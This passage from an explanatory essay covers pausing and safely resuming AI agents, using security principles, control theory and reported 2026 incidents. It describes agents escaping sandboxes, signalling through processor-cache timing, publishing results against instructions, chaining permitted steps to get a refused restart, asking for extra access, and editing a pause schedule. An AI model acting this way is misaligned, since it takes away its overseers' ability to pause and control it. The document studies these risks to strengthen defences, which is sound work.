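The quantity on the left measures how much the outgoing traffic reveals about the private data. A single 200-byte message can leak at most 1,600 bits, however many searches the researcher makes. The limit fails if the private agent can signal in some other way, for example by varying when it sends messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce the limit.

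Even if the maintenance agent could choose only among 16 prepared web searches, its choices could leak a password. Each choice would reveal at most $\log_2 16=4$ bits, not counting its timing, but one search a minute for an hour could reveal 240 bits, or 30 bytes. An operator who allows such searches should limit their number as well as their wording.

Searching a separate copy of the logs avoids most of these problems. The agent's searches can't slow the live database, and they never leave the company. The copy costs money to store and is always slightly out of date, but the monitoring feed supplies the numbers that change fastest.

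### When a displayed prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can affect the world as soon as somebody reads it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this a formal treatment. Let $\theta$ be the forecaster's choice of model, or in the simplest case its choice of forecast. Outcomes $z$ then come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on that choice. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the error of forecast $\theta$ when the outcome is $z$, the expected error is

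$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

Ordinary forecasting is the special case in which $D$ doesn't depend on $\theta$.

Suppose that 12% of requests would fail in half an hour if nobody saw a forecast. The engineer throttles harder when the forecast is worse, so that a displayed forecast of $f$ percent leads on average to an error rate of

$$12-0.5f$$

The agent displays a forecast of 12%, and the actual rate is 6%. In the next similar incident it displays 6%, the engineer relaxes, and the rate is 9%. If the agent keeps displaying the last result, its forecasts go to 9%, 7.5% and 8.25% and settle at 8%, where displaying 8% produces a rate of 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to one when the error measure is well behaved and outcomes react weakly enough to the forecast.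 In this example, a one-point change in the forecast must change the rate by less than one point. If the engineer's reaction were twice as strong, the forecasts would alternate between 12% and 0% indefinitely.

A stable forecast can also cause a disaster. Suppose the engineer takes the whole service offline for emergency repairs whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. Every request then fails, so a forecast of 100% is exactly right, while the forecast of 8% typically misses by a point or two because of random variation. An agent trained to make accurate forecasts would therefore score best by predicting a total failure and thereby causing it.

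An agent with frozen weights is under no such training pressure during a pause. But it could mistakenly predict a total failure, and the outcome would appear to confirm the prediction. If the company later trained the agent on the accuracy of its displayed forecasts, that training would reward the agent for the outage.

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose scoring a system only on predictions that nobody reads in time to act on them. The software could record the maintenance agent's forecast in each incident and then, with probability 1 in 20, hide it until the incident is over. Only the hidden forecasts would count towards the agent's score. A forecast of 100% would no longer score well, because the rate would be about 12% when nobody saw the forecast. The method requires the agent to commit to a forecast before it knows whether the software will hide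 it, and to care only about its score in the current incident.

The method produces only about 20 scored forecasts in 400 incidents, and the engineers have to handle those 20 incidents without the agent's help. They also have to read each forecast they do see as a prediction of what would happen if nobody had seen it. For example, the agent might display 12%, and the rate might turn out to be 6% because the engineer throttled after seeing the forecast.

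Pausing an agent makes hidden forecasts easier to collect, at least when the engineers already know how to handle the incident. The software can record the agent's predictions and proposals and keep them hidden until the system has recovered. But if an operator might need a warning that a disk is filling up, the software should show it immediately, even though this makes the agent's accuracy harder to judge.

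### Principles from computer security

The settings in the permission table follow from fairly old ideas, including the principle of least privilege in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. When the operator pauses the maintenance agent, its job changes from repairing the server to watching it, so it no longer needs a credential that can restart the database.

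Their principle of separation of privilege is to prefer a lock that needs two keys, held by different parties, to a lock that needs one. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. Restarting the agent would require both its own request and a release from a person or program it doesn't control. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. If a developer installs a new tool during a pause, the tool should start disabled.

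These principles limit who can use a resource but not where the information goes afterwards. Information-flow rules cover that. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, dealt with secrecy: someone with a low clearance can't read secret data, and someone who has read secret data can't write it to a less secret place. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, reversed the rules to protect trustworthy data from untrustworthy sources. If $s$ is the secrecy level of a source or destination and $i$ its integrity level, data may flow from $x$ to $y$ only if

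$$s(x)\le s(y)\quad\text{and}\quad i(x)\ge i(y)$$

Suppose the paused maintenance agent has read customer records, which are secret, and a support ticket, which anyone could have written. Everything it produces from then on counts as secret and untrusted, because either source may have influenced it. The rules give these results:

| Destination | Cleared for secret data? | Accepts untrusted data? | May the agent send there? |
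|---|---|---|---|
| Public web search | No | Yes | No |
| Database commands | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent notes | Yes | No | No |
| Draft notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the permission table follows from these two labels. The permanent notes are closed because the agent may later act on them. A person who checks a draft note can raise its integrity level and move it to the permanent notes.

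Following the rules strictly would also stop an active agent from restarting a database after it had read a single support ticket. That would seriously hinder its work. A paused agent isn't supposed to issue commands, so a pause is a good time to apply the rules strictly.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The Lethal Trifecta for AI Agents* (Willison, 2025) applies the same concern to language-model agents. The dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who hides "send the customer list to this address" in a support ticket will fail if the agent can't access the list, doesn't read the ticket, or can't send data outside.

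*Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025) turned this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human approval or some other reliable check. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can still be enough for harm, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state could do damage without seeing any private data.

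Blocking execution seems to remove the third property, but it does so only if the operator also blocks outside queries:

| What the operator blocks | Private data | Untrusted content | Change or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only; web search still works | Yes | Yes | Yes, through search terms |
| Commands and outside queries | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but the agent writes permanent notes | Yes | Yes | Not during the pause, but possibly afterwards |

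The bottom row shows a gap in a rule that counts properties within one session. While the agent can't act, it reads a hostile ticket and saves the ticket's instruction as a note. It then reads the note in a later session, when execution has been restored. No single session has to contain both the original ticket and the power to act on it. The draft file closes this gap if the person who checks the notes recognises the instruction.

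Keeping the hostile text away from the agent is safer. Eisenach and colleagues describe a quarantined reader, a temporary agent with no files and no network access. A program gives it the untrusted page and a question, such as whether the page reports a certain kind of bug, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. A hidden instruction that takes over the temporary agent can only change which of these three answers it returns. Each answer carries at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits of influence, provided its timing reveals nothing more. Sixty support tickets, with one answer each, could pass on at most about 95 bits. Any of the answers could still be wrong, and the protection disappears if the main agent also opens the tickets.

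### Enforcing the separation

An operator can't rely on an agent to follow an "observe only" instruction. She should enforce the pause by removing the agent's means to act, so that the pause holds regardless of what the agent has read or decides.

One way is to use separate identities for observing and acting. Microsoft recommends different roles, or different tools, for reading and writing when a workflow both gathers evidence and makes repairs. The maintenance agent's program could hold a credential that opens only the monitoring feed and the copied logs. Only the execution gate would hold the separate credential for the database's controls, so the agent could never use it directly, even before the pause.

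Eisenach and colleagues go further and hide the tools that an agent isn't allowed to use. An agent without network access sees no web tool, rather than one that refuses its calls. This creates a small problem for a pause, since an agent that can't see the restart tool can't propose a restart by calling it. The harness could replace the restart tool with a "propose restart" tool that only writes to the log.

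Pauses also need credentials that expire quickly. An access token is data that proves its holder's permission for a limited time. If tokens last an hour and the operator pauses the agent at a random moment, the agent could still act for another 30 minutes on average. With five-minute tokens, the average is two and a half minutes, which is still long enough for a restart. The pause button therefore has to revoke the tokens immediately, with their short life as a backup in case revocation fails. Microsoft recommends a shutdown mechanism that actually invalidates credentials, and regular practice in using it.

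Many databases check credentials only when a program connects, so revoking a token may not close a connection that is already open. The operator's software has to close those connections or route every command through a gate that rechecks credentials. Microsoft advises that each tool and service recheck permissions on every call instead of trusting the program that made it.

Approvals given before the pause can cause the same trouble as old tokens. One version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. It blocked all of them after Jing made each approval expire on use. An approval also has to match the exact file that will run. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless script and then edit it. It would also be sensible to cancel every unused approval when the agent is paused.

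A one-way feed lets the agent receive data but physically prevents it from sending queries. Companies that run power stations and similar plants use data diodes, devices that can transmit in only one direction. A monitoring system can send the error rate to the agent through a diode, and no cable carries anything back. The agent can't request a lost reading, so the sender should number the readings to make gaps visible. Software can imitate a diode by letting the monitoring system write to a queue that the agent can only read, but a configuration mistake could then let the agent send data back.

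Separating permission to observe from permission to execute doesn't help if the agent can change its own permissions. In L3M, a person sets the top-level permissions, and an agent can pass some of its own on to agents it creates but can't grant itself any. The harness refuses requests to give a new agent more permissions than its creator has. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of these checks in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs about them. They note that the proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system, and don't cover an agent with an unrestricted command line.

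Any agents that the maintenance agent created before the pause have to be paused too. If one of them can restart the database, it could still do so with only the parent paused. L3M likewise covers the whole family of agents when it permanently retires one.

An agent can also ask a person for more access. In one of Jing's tests, an agent did so unprompted after its action was refused. The request failed because nobody was there to grant it. Jing didn't measure how often people would grant such requests, but a tired operator might well approve one.

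### How much the controls achieve

Jing tested a system that divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The benchmark contained 313 cases, and its main attack figures come from 117 commands that disguised a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form.

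| Protection | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the text of a command | 43.6% |
| The complete set of roles, approvals and records | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

Dividing the roles accounts for part of the improvement, but the sandbox cut the remaining attacks by three quarters. A rule that searches a command for a forbidden path can miss an unusual spelling of that path. The operating system determines which file the command would touch, so the spelling matters much less.

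The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran a set of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) had an effect. The percentages are close, but none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed had an effect. A direct comparison is stronger evidence. Of the 88 commands that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, 45 worked only without it and none worked only with it.

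The protected system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), all because the policy gate allowed changes in the temporary folder but the sandbox allowed them only in the working folder. An operator who sets up an observe-only mode could make the same mistake by permitting a log search in the agent's role but not in the network rules.

For comparison, Jing told three recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. They let through 90% to 100% of the disguised commands. But Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request. The models would have done better with a person answering, so these figures overstate how often instructions would fail in a supervised pause. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* is also a single-author preprint, and Jing ran the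 tests on one Windows computer.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to the information-flow rules. Its framework, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each program may do and the programs can't change that policy. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database, and keeps a graph of how information has moved among them. A policy can then allow an action, block it, or ask the user, depending on the path that led to it. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in tests on existing benchmarks, including confused-deputy attacks. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

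A 0% attack success rate on a benchmark applies only to the attacks in that benchmark. SEAgent also assumes that an agent oversteps its permissions only when outside text prompts it to. An operator can't make that assumption if she paused the agent because she suspects the agent itself.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside $T_q$, the smallest set of actions that a user's request $q$ requires. In ordinary work nobody knows $T_q$ in advance, so it is hard to tell a necessary command from an excessive one. A pause removes most of this difficulty because it permits no effects. If the agent can't run commands at all, the policy doesn't need to detect a disguised restart. The policy must still screen queries if the operator allows them, so a short list of permitted searches is easier to defend than a general search tool.

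### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to make this distinction in July 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one by one.

In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers.

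Of the eight permissions, the pause turned off weight updates, queries and execution. Grouping queries with execution makes sense, since an LLM agent searches the web and runs code through the same kind of tool call. The wording suggests that a model without tools could still receive text, make predictions and answer people.

The exact boundary is less clear because "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or also to training and evaluation. Business Standard took the pause to cover all training and evaluation. OpenAI later wrote that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause may therefore also have covered internal inference without tools. An operator who defines a pause by tool use should list the tools, because employees can't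 tell from "broadly" whether a calculator counts.

Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, and OpenAI announced this on October 23. The models have their tools back, but with a different limit. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training can use browsers and run code in an environment with no connection to the live internet, and that they search a stored copy of the web instead. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) also describes the stored copy as a replacement for live access.

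The new limit allows the agent to use tools, but only inside a closed environment. A search of the stored copy can't change a website, reveal to its owner what the agent is looking for, or send the owner any data. The maintenance agent's copied logs serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. In both cases the agent gives up recent information, which matters less for training a model than for watching a server.

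The closed environment must actually contain the agents. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of agents to attack it, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. Engadget reports that agents also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. No list of permissions would have included that channel, and a hidden route like this would break the leakage limit in L3M.

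OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents found and added two independent controls, either of which would have stopped the September incident. But nearly all the evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI itself. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had reviewed its internal system and found further vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI plans to keep models in training off the live internet until better safeguards justify access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't described those safeguards.

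## Bringing a paused agent back into action

Even if the execution gate held and the maintenance agent changed nothing during an hour-long pause, opening the gate can cause an outage. The agent's plan may rest on the old 8% error rate, or the operator may have approved a restart for a situation that no longer exists. Having its proposals blocked for an hour may also have pushed the agent towards a more drastic plan than it would otherwise have chosen.

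### Approvals that outlive their reasons

Khan's four guarantees do not, by design, cover whether the data behind a decision are still current, so a gate can satisfy all four and still release an approved restart an hour late.

An operator can cover this herself by attaching conditions to her approval. Let $t_a$ be the time at which she approved the restart, $T$ the longest she is willing to let the approval stand, and $x_i$ the facts she relied on, each with a tolerance $\delta_i$. The gate then releases the restart at time $t$ only if

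$$t-t_a\le T\quad\text{and}\quad |x_i(t)-x_i(t_a)|\le\delta_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

She might approve a restart when the error rate is 8% and no customers are connected, and let the approval stand for five minutes as long as the rate moves by no more than two percentage points and no customers connect. If the rate falls to 1% after three minutes, the approval lapses. The time limit guards against changes in facts she didn't think to list. The gate should take the readings itself, because an agent with an outdated context could supply outdated values. Very tight tolerances would be a nuisance, though. If the error rate normally varies by three points, most approvals would lapse before anyone could use them, and she would probably start approving without looking.

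### Integral windup

Control engineers have long worked with machines that keep observing while a person has the controls. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the most common type of industrial controller, which computes its command from the error $e$, the gap between a target and a measurement. A simple version adds two terms:

$$u(t)=k_p\,e(t)+k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

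The first term reacts to the present error, and the second accumulates past errors. The accumulation keeps adjusting the command until the error is gone, so if the system settles at all, it settles at the target.

But the second term also keeps growing when the command has no effect, which engineers call integral windup. In one of Åström and Murray's simulations, a car on cruise control meets a hill so steep that it slows down even at full throttle. The integral term grows the whole time. When the car regains its target speed 20 seconds later, the controller's output is still above full throttle, so the car overshoots the target and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

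A person at the controls can cause it too. Suppose a controller heats a tank by opening a steam valve, and a technician takes over and holds the valve at 10% for 300 seconds. The tank stays 2 degrees too cold. With $k_p=1$ and $k_i=0.1$ per second, the controller's command is by then

$$u=1\cdot2+0.1\cdot2\cdot300=2+60=62$$

When the technician switches back to automatic, the valve jumps from 10% to 62%. The tank would then have to stay 2 degrees too hot for four minutes before the command returned to 10%.

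Resetting the integral term from 60 to 8 just before the switch removes the jump, because the automatic command is then $2+8=10$, the same as the manual command. *Implementation*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control*, calls a switch with matching commands "bumpless transfer".

Åström and Murray's controller makes this correction continuously. While the technician holds the valve at $u_m$, the controller feeds the difference between that setting and its own command $u_a$ back into the integral term $z$:

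$$\frac{dz}{dt}=k_i\,e+k_{aw}\,(u_m-u_a)$$

For a constant error, the command settles at $u_a=u_m+k_i e/k_{aw}$. With $k_{aw}=2$ per second, a value from the cruise-control example, the command settles at 10.1, so the valve moves 0.1 points at the switch instead of 52. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes this kind of tracking as a feature of the company's industrial controllers.

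Where an agent should start when it resumes depends on what happened while it was paused. *Control System Applications* (Levine, 2018), as quoted by Taylor & Francis, gives a different rule for a controller that regulates a liquid's acidity by adding chemicals. Operators switch the controller to manual when the pump that feeds the liquid stops, and the controller resumes with its previous output when the pump restarts. This makes sense if little changes while the pump is off. In the tank example, somebody else was acting during the pause, so the controller should start from that person's setting. Likewise, the maintenance agent's plan should start from the throttle limit that the engineer left in place.

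Bumpless transfer doesn't change the controller's target. If the tank remained 2 degrees too cold after the switch, the command would climb by 0.2 percentage points per second and reach 62% after 260 seconds. That would give the technician more than four minutes to notice and take over again.

### What winds up in a planning agent

Problems can build up around a paused LLM agent, much as error builds up in a controller's integral term. A harness that holds blocked commands instead of refusing them could queue sixty restarts in an hour. A scheduler might raise a task's priority the longer it waits. The agent's context could also fill with lines such as "restart blocked, errors continue", which might make a drastic step look justified.

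There is little evidence on whether a model becomes more determined each time it is refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it got past the restriction after an hour. This behavior shows the persistence OpenAI had trained for, but not that the model's determination grew with each refusal.

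The nearest equivalent to tracking is to keep telling the agent what the engineer does. Åström and Murray give similar advice for controllers that contain an observer, a component that estimates a system's hidden state from commands and measurements. The observer must receive the command that took effect, not the one the controller issued. If the tank's observer was given 62% as the valve position when the valve was at 10%, it would greatly overestimate the tank's heat loss. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes that its blocked restart went through.

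*Advanced PID Control* also covers settings that change while the controller runs. Suppose an engineer doubles $k_i$ to 0.2 after the technician's reset. A controller that stores the accumulated error, 80, and multiplies it by $k_i$ would compute an integral term of 16 instead of 8, and the valve would jump to 18%. Storing the product instead avoids the jump. A company that replaces an agent's model during a pause faces a harder version of this problem, because the new model may act differently on the same notes. The operator can at least give both models the same saved state and compare their proposals before she opens the gate.

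An agent is harder to reset than the technician's controller. The controller keeps its history in one number, which somebody can read, change from 60 to 8 and check. An agent's inclination to restart the database may be spread over hundreds of lines of context, and no formula identifies which lines to delete. Some of them may also record why a restart is dangerous. Software also can't calculate the difference between a restart and a throttle limit and feed it back, as it can with two valve positions. The practical substitute is to make the agent plan again from a short summary of the current situation.

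### Agents that continue on old assumptions

Replanning can fail even when somebody tells the agent exactly what has changed. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with agents that carry out tasks on websites. They took 165 tasks involving online shopping, maps, a forum and other sites, and rewrote each one so that the agent started with a faulty instruction. Partway through, by default at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, a message from the user put the instruction right. There were three types of interruption:

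- An addition supplies a missing requirement.
- A revision corrects a mistake.
- A retraction removes a requirement that the user no longer wants.

The table gives success rates for six models. The first two columns cover a single addition. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which three messages of mixed types together supplied the correct instruction.

| Model | Addition never sent | Addition sent | Three mixed messages |
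|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

For revisions, most models almost never succeeded without the correction, while Opus succeeded more than half the time with it. Retractions made less difference because agents often completed the task without them.

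Outdated information can remain on a website as well as in an agent's context. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent didn't properly replace the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported the time difference for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated before answering. The maintenance agent could also leave outdated changes in place, such as a server it took out of service just before the pause, and a new plan has to account for them.

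Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often keep working from outdated assumptions, but they don't count how many failures had this cause. They also compare the interrupted agents with agents that never received the message. Comparing them with agents that had the full instruction from the start would be more informative, since some of these tasks may be too hard for the models.

The study tests how agents handle changed instructions and doesn't cover long pauses. Nothing happened on the websites while the agent was away, and the user told the agent what had changed. After an hour's pause, an agent may have to find out for itself which of its facts are out of date, which is probably harder. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer ones may do better.

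Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and few came later. On tasks of this length, an operator would learn most by watching the first ten actions after the agent resumes.

### How OpenAI restored access to a long-horizon model

Access to OpenAI's persistent model was paused and then restored in 2026. Restoring access raised many of the same questions as bringing back a paused agent, although the pause didn't involve a running agent that kept observing.

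A limited group inside OpenAI had been using the model when it began to take unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. In one case, it published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only in an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.

OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can together have an effect nobody would approve. For example, the maintenance agent might lower the database's connection limit, shorten a timeout, and then mark the database as unhealthy so that standard recovery software restarts it. An approval system that checked each step separately might allow all three, giving the agent the restart that the operator had refused. When the monitor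 detects signs of such a sequence, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them under the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. The same command could have caused an outage on a company's database server, so the severity rating depended partly on luck and on where the model was running.

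A replay also doesn't repeat the original run exactly. OpenAI notes that randomness and imperfect reconstruction can make the model act differently, and a replay without incident may only mean that the model didn't try the same thing again.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access with the monitor running. It set the monitor to be cautious at first, then tuned it to interrupt people less. After several weeks, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it didn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the monitor caught. It published the account in the same month as its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a few weeks without serious circumvention by one model provide only modest reassurance.

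### A procedure for resumption

The operator can combine these lessons into six steps, with the gate closed until the last one:

1. Compare the agent's state with the copy saved at the pause. She lists what has changed in its context, notes, tools, credentials and model version. The case for this step is an argument, not a measurement: she can't judge a change that she doesn't know about.
2. Review what the agent learned. If she used buffered learning, people have already done most of this. Otherwise somebody reads the new notes and checks them against the engineer's change log. This step also rests on argument.
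3. Discard pending actions and old approvals. The evidence here is comparatively good, since Khan reproduced effects that ran twice on resumption, and windup is well understood in controllers. Work that the agent left half done needs separate treatment, because a person has to decide whether to finish it or undo it.
4. Make the agent replan from current data. It should receive fresh readings, the engineer's changes and a list of its own earlier effects. The web-navigation study supports the need for this step but also shows that supplying the new facts is often not enough. The agent should therefore list the facts behind its plan, so that software can check them against the monitoring system.
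5. Run the agent in shadow mode to see what it would do now. If the operator paused it for misbehaviour, she should also replay the situation that led to the pause, as OpenAI did.
6. Restore permissions in stages. OpenAI's limited return is the main example, and it offers no comparison with a model that got everything back at once.

A routine approval needs only steps 3 and 4, which software can complete in seconds. All six steps are worth doing when the operator suspects misbehaviour or corrupted input.

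In the first stage, the maintenance agent might search the live logs. It could then change the throttle limit with approval, later change it without approval, and finally restart databases with approval. If it took an unexplained action at any stage, it would return to the previous stage.

A record without serious mistakes is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it may seem. If each action independently has probability $p$ of being a serious mistake, the chance of seeing none in $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$. An agent with $p=5\%$ would complete 59 actions without a serious mistake about one time in twenty. To rule out $p=1\%$ with the same confidence, the operator would need 299 actions without one. The agent might change the throttle limit that often in a few weeks, but it might restart a database only twice a month, and 299 restarts would take more than twelve years. Real mistakes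 also tend to cluster in unusual situations, which makes a period without mistakes even less informative. The operator should therefore base the stages mainly on how much damage one mistake could do, and might never remove the approval requirement for restarts.

### Pauses announced in advance

Some of these difficulties are smaller if the agent knows a pause is coming. It can finish a short task, put off a long one and write a note about anything incomplete. Orseau and Armstrong left this case open, but they wanted such an agent to protect its current tasks from the pause without resisting the pause itself.

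The two aims conflict because an agent that accounts for future pauses can work out that it would often do better without them.

Suppose it is 1:30 a.m., a pause will run from 2:00 to 3:00, and the maintenance agent is choosing when to move a database, which takes 50 minutes. Finishing now earns 10 points, finishing after the pause earns 9, and being interrupted halfway loses 6. The agent also has access to the calendar that controls the pause.

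| Plan | Actual result | Result if the pause comes at 2:00 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | −6 | −6 |
| Wait until 3:00 | 9 | 9 |
| Postpone the pause in the calendar, then start | 10 | −6 |

An agent that maximises the actual result edits the calendar. One possible remedy, which Orseau and Armstrong don't propose, is to make the agent evaluate every plan as if the time of the pause were fixed from outside. With $a$ for the plan, $U$ for its result and $T$ for the time of the pause, it would maximise

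$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[U\mid do(a),\,do(T=\text{2:00})\bigr]$$

Editing the calendar then gains nothing, and the agent waits.

This sketch is untested, and it leaves a loophole. At 1:55 the agent could schedule the database move to run automatically at 2:10, and the move would go ahead even though the pause had begun on time. The gate therefore has to check effects when they commit, including the effects of jobs the agent scheduled earlier. An agent that treats the pause time as fixed also has no reason to mention that a short delay would save a lot of work. It needs a separate instruction to report anything that will be unfinished at 2:00, so that a person can decide whether to reschedule the pause.

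Advance notice is equally useful to an agent that intends to get around the pause. An operator should announce a pause for nightly maintenance, but she should pause the agent without warning if she suspects it of misbehaving.
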